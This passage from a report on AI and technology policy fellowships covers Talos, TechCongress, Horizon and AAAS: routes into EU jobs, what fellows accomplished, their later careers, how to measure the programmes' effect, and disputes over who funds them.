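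Talos has kept most of this design. About 50 people a year take the online course, which includes readings, guest speakers and a policy brief, and then meet officials and researchers in Brussels. Talos matches its strongest fellows with paid placements at hosts including the Centre for European Policy Studies, SaferAI and the OECD's AI policy group. In 2026 it also planned a separate programme for people with at least ten years' experience.

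Talos fellows have much less access to government placements than Horizon fellows, partly because of who funds Talos. Most of its budget has come from Coefficient Giving, the American foundation that also funded CSET. In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Talos Network said that some European institutions hesitate to accept staff paid by a single US donor, or have rules against it. It sought €200,000 from other donors, mainly for government placements. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported a $129,000 grant to Talos. The Institute is also based in the US and has hosted Talos fellows, so its money may do little to ease these concerns.

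In the same appeal, Talos reported that 58 of its 83 alumni since 2022, or 70%, had moved into work that contributes directly to AI policy and safety. This is a high share for a small programme, but the total combines the Commission with think tanks and British government bodies, so it does not show how many alumni entered the EU institutions. Talos also chose these people for their promise, and many might have found similar work without the programme. One reader of the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have had their jobs, which Talos's figures do not show.

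### What experienced staff advise

Advice on Brussels is much less detailed than 80,000 Hours' guides to Washington. *Talos Network*, a short entry on the organisation's job board, describes the Talos fellowship but does not compare it with a traineeship or a contract. Much of the other advice comes from forum posts by small groups of insiders, and some of it predates the AI Office's enforcement work.

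The most useful advice in *More EAs should consider working for the EU* is to choose the unit carefully. A unit is a small team within a Commission department, and its staff can have a lot of say over technical details, such as which tests AI companies must run on their models. The post, written by Commission staff, argues that influence depends much more on the unit than on seniority, and that most Commission jobs offer fairly little influence. The first unit also tends to shape later career moves. Outsiders can't easily tell which units matter, so the post strongly recommends talking to insiders before accepting an offer.

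Hearing about temporary jobs also takes contacts, because the Commission often advertises them only internally. The post therefore recommends the Blue Book traineeship even to people who have worked for a year or two. It argues that work experience and a technical, legal or economics background improve the odds of staying on. One reader said the post matched their own experience, but thought the low odds and lack of choice over units made the traineeship unattractive to anyone with some experience. For people who could get an AI Office contract, the reader's case is stronger than the post's, because that job puts them in a relevant unit from the start.

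### A worked example

Take an EU citizen with a master's degree in machine learning, two years at a software company and a good command of two EU languages. She starts looking in December 2026 and has not yet applied for anything.

| Route | Next opportunity | Length | Likely work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office contract | The next call for technology specialists | 1 year, extendable to 6 | Testing models, investigating breaches |
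| Blue Book | October 2027 intake | 5 months | Supporting policy work in a Commission department |
| Schuman | Apply in May 2027, start in October | 5 months | Research, IT or administration in the Parliament |
| Assistant to a member | Any vacancy | Depends on the member | Amendments, briefings, negotiations |
| Talos | The next cohort | About 2 months, plus 4–6 months if placed | Think tank research |
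| AD 5 competition | The next generalist round; the last gap was seven years | Permanent | General policy work |
| AD 7 data science competition | A future round, once she has five years' experience | Permanent | Data science |

Secondment is closed to her unless she first joins a public administration.

An AI Office contract fits her best, because it uses her training immediately and pays a full salary. She has missed the 2026 call, but she can join EPSO's register for contract staff at any time. In the meantime she could keep her job and apply to Talos, which would introduce her to people who know the AI Office and might hear about vacancies.

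She would give up more for a Blue Book traineeship than a new graduate would, because she would be leaving an engineer's salary for about €1,500 a month. Her chance of staying on is perhaps 10–20%, or somewhat better given her background. The Commission's Junior Professionals Programme lets some junior staff stay longer, but it accepts only people with less than three years' work experience after their bachelor's degree. She would pass that limit at about the time an October 2027 traineeship ended. The traineeship makes sense for her mainly if she has no contacts in Brussels and no AI Office call is open by the spring.

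## What fellows have produced and where they went next

A fellowship can lead to useful work during the term, a policy career afterwards and, eventually, a change in policy. There is less evidence for each of these outcomes than for the one before. Fellows and their supervisors have described the daily work in some detail, and the programmes publish figures on later careers, but there is very little evidence about effects on policy.

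### Work during the fellowship

TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. It also credits them with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. It says they managed an investigation into the allegations of Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, and helped to draft a House report on technology monopolies. TechCongress doesn't say which fellow did what. It describes the work as happening "on and off the Hill", so alumni may have done some of it after their fellowships.

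Official records are little help, because they name members of Congress and seldom their staff. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the Altman hearing in May 2023, and Representative Jim McGovern sponsored the bill that became the Uyghur act. Congress had been considering versions of that bill since 2020, well over a year before it became law. A fellow may have got it past an obstacle at the right moment, but so many people worked on it that "driving enactment" seems too strong without more detail. The claim about the Altman hearing is easier to believe, because fellows often help with hearings.

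Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven supervisors for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped staff hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Half of the fellows were about three months into their terms, so these counts probably understate what fellows do in a full year. But the low number for bills fits TechCongress's own statement that passing a law during a fellowship is "honestly rare".

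Fellows were especially useful in meetings with companies and lobbyists, where they could tell whether a technical claim was sound. One noticed in the first month that an agency had not updated its privacy protections as the law required. Another phoned other offices to argue against technology proposals that seemed misguided, sometimes successfully. Officials similarly told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that they had done good mostly by stopping harmful policies. One fellow with a lot of policy experience credited their success more to being an activist than to being a technologist. An engineer who knows the subject but not how to get things done in an office may achieve much less.

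Shorr's interviews are better evidence of what fellows do than of how well they do it. The evaluation began with questions from TechCongress's founder, and Shorr writes that it did not focus on "probing for weakness". Shorr put suggestions about TechCongress's operations in a separate, confidential report.

In IEEE-USA InSight, a materials scientist sponsored by IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, gives a more detailed account of work on legislation during a year as a fellow with Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Several years earlier, Luján had written a bill on training technology leaders at the national laboratories and got it through the House, where he was then a member. The fellow updated the text, worked with a Republican cosponsor and reintroduced the bill in the Senate. It became law as part of the much larger CHIPS and Science Act.

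The same fellow helped write a Senate bill on wildfire risk, related to one that House committee staff had developed. The fellow collected comments from agencies, researchers and companies, and worked through many drafts with the Senate's lawyers. Luján introduced the bill with eight other senators backing it, and the fellow then handed it over to colleagues. The fellow estimated that only 2–3% of bills become law. Someone who stays for a year will often leave before knowing whether a bill has passed.

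The clearest published examples of Horizon fellows' AI work concern export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites two from Horizon's own profiles. One fellow worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee on "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether the controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

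Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act, so it is unclear what part, if any, the fellow played.

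Only a small part of the record of AAAS fellows concerns AI. In 2023, for example, AAAS credited them with helping to pass a law on the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation. A more systematic assessment covers 133 AAAS fellows who worked at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, between 2018 and 2022. Programme managers met each fellow's mentor alone, then the mentor and fellow together, then the fellow alone. They asked mentors to rate statements such as "the fellow's scientific input was evident in the office's work".

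The feedback was "quite positive", though the pandemic stopped most overseas travel, which disappointed many fellows. The mentors could speak frankly because they were interviewed alone. But the interviewers worked for AAAS and for the contractor that employed the fellows, and both organizations had an interest in good results.

### Where fellows go afterwards

TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (about 27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Five of the 35 came from the 2025 cohort. Connor Sandagata, for example, worked on AI and science policy for Senator Mike Rounds as a fellow, then became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data centre permits. Rahul Hebbar joined the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to cover export controls on emerging technology. The 35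 seem to include everyone who took such a job, so fewer may still work in Congress.

TechCongress tells applicants that about a third of its alumni stay in government, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs more focused on policy. In its profile on a jobs site, however, it claims that "over two-thirds" stay in the public sector. The simplest explanation is that the larger figure includes civil society and think tanks. Most readers would take "public sector" to mean government, so a third is the better estimate of how many fellows become officials or congressional staff.

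The third of fellows who leave for industry may still affect policy. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021) that one former fellow was working on AI ethics at Microsoft and another was head of security for Google Chrome. Others had gone into government, as a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department and as policy director of the Defense Department's AI centre. Moore chose these examples to attract applicants, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence about the typical fellow.

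A fellowship can also improve someone's work outside government. Lars Schönander had dealt with congressional staff while at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and felt strange making recommendations without knowing what it was like to make policy in Congress. In TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, he says that working for a Senate committee made him a more effective advocate. Toner described the same benefit in 2019, though Schönander's account is a testimonial on a recruitment page.

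Horizon reports higher figures. According to its 2026 notice, reposted by Binghamton University, over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated review by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives the figure at the time as 100%. Both figures count policy jobs as well as government ones, so the fair comparison is with TechCongress's two-thirds. A junior fellow who starts at a think tank and stays there would count as a success without ever working in government.

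Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, and all of them felt that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence that it changes careers, although people often feel grateful to a programme that paid them and found them a job. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

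AAAS has more than 4,600 alumni, and its published figures on them are harder to interpret. It reports that 88% gained lasting professional connections and 76% continued to advocate for specific policies, but it gives no sample size or response rate alongside these percentages. If alumni who stayed in policy were more likely to respond, the true shares could be much lower. The percentages also do not show how many alumni work in government.

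### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

None of these figures shows how much difference the programme made, because they don't show what would have happened without it. TechCongress selects people partly for their potential as leaders in technology policy and their plans for using the fellowship in their careers, so many of them would probably have reached policy jobs by another route. *Who Does Science and Technology Policy?* (Trapani and Santos Pavez, 2024) reports on a survey of people in the field, whose most common routes in were university research and work at a federal or state agency.

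A better test also follows applicants who nearly got a fellowship. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) did this for four other American programmes, including the Presidential Management Fellows. It used public professional profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and finalists for up to nine years after they applied. Finalists were people who reached the last stage but did not get an offer or a placement.

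The researchers subtracted the change in government employment among finalists from the change among fellows. This removes fixed differences between the groups, such as fellows having started with more government experience. The programme made fellows 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after it ended. The effect shrank over time but lasted until at least eight years after the fellowship began.

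However, 57% of the rejected finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period, though they were more likely than fellows to end up in universities and private companies. A programme that took credit for every alumnus in government would therefore be counting many who would have got there anyway.

The 30-point effect may be too high for TechCongress or Horizon because, unlike them, the Presidential Management Fellows programme could lead straight to a permanent job. The estimate would also be too high if selectors picked the finalists who were becoming most committed to government, since it would include some of the effect of that commitment. But the study shows that a fellowship can have a lasting effect on careers, even among people keen enough to reach the final stage.

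TechCongress could run a similar study, because it interviews finalists whom it then rejects. With 130 fellows and 130 rejected finalists, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points. An effect of 30 points would stand out, but one of five points would be indistinguishable from chance.

Suppose that 90% of Horizon fellows and 60% of near-miss applicants ended up in policy jobs. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the programme would be responsible for about a third of its apparent successes. The 60% is invented, but without a real comparison figure, nobody can tell how much of Horizon's 90% is due to the fellowship.

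### Effects on policy

Even a good study of careers would not show whether fellows improve policy. Moore told New America that one fellow had "authored" many billions of dollars of broadband funding in a pandemic relief bill. The fellow may well have written the text, but Congress might have funded broadband anyway, because schools had closed and millions of people were working from home. The fellow's contribution could have been to change who received the money or how quickly, which would still matter a great deal with so much money involved.

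Host offices also differ from other offices before a fellow arrives. Shorr found that the member's committee assignments were the deciding factor in seven of ten decisions to take a fellow. An office about to deal with technology bills has more reason to want a technologist, and it would probably produce more technology policy than other offices even without one. To isolate a fellow's effect, a researcher would need to compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

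The case that fellows make a difference is stronger for the fellowship itself than for the jobs that follow. During the fellowship, the office usually gains an extra worker. When a former fellow later takes a staff job, they fill a position someone else would have filled, so the office gains only the difference between the former fellow and the next-best candidate. That difference could be large in an office where nobody else understands AI, or close to nothing.

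TechCongress also hopes to change how Congress hires. Shorr says fellows are meant to show offices that technical staff are worth having, so that the offices start paying for their own. The 35 alumni in staff jobs suggest that this sometimes happens. But more than ten years after the first TechCongress fellows arrived, Irwin reported that Representative Moran's search for a full-time AI fellow appeared to be the only one of its kind in the House. Others may follow Moran's example, though AI's rapid progress could explain that at least as well as the fellowships do.

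### The dispute over private funding

If fellows do influence policy, it matters who pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that first funded Horizon, was paying for fellows in offices central to AI legislation. According to Fortune's summary of the article (2023), these included the offices of the three senators leading that work with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Senator Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Politico's article raised the concern that this network could draw Congress away from more immediate rules on technology companies.

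The Chronicle of Philanthropy also noted that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of inserting its staff into Congress, which he called "a conflict of interest".

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host office direct each fellow's work. The Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubt the case for export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

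In 2023 Politico raised the concern that fellows might help technology companies escape rules. By 2025 the Examiner was criticising them for supporting export controls, which restrict what chip companies can sell. Stretton's description of the fellows as agents of the AI industry is therefore hard to accept as a general claim. A narrower criticism still applies, because many effective altruists favour export controls and Horizon's early funder was a leading supporter of effective altruism.

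The examples of export control work are weak evidence that donors direct fellows. Both host offices handle export controls anyway, so anyone working on technology there would probably deal with them. Banks's bill would be better evidence if his fellow had proposed it, but nobody has shown that.

Donors can still influence policy without giving fellows instructions. By paying for experts in AI and biotechnology, they give those subjects more staff time than Congress would otherwise have funded. Horizon also chooses the fellows, and its selection process may attract people who share its funders' concerns even without an ideological test. In its reply, Horizon mostly addresses who controls the fellows' daily work, not this kind of influence. Whether the influence is a problem depends partly on whether Congress was neglecting those subjects before.

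TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and says no funder provides more than 20% of its budget or has a say in selection, training or placement. Fellows must also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, but it has relied more heavily on one donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a digest of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. A single grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided $11.8 million (39%) of this. Moskovitz and Tuna were also the main donors behind Open Philanthropy.

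A ban on corporate money still allows donations from fortunes made in technology, and money also moves between the programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of Horizon's finances, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. These sums are small for those organisations, and TechCongress could accept its grant without breaking its 20% rule. But an applicant who chose TechCongress to avoid Horizon's donors would not avoid them entirely.
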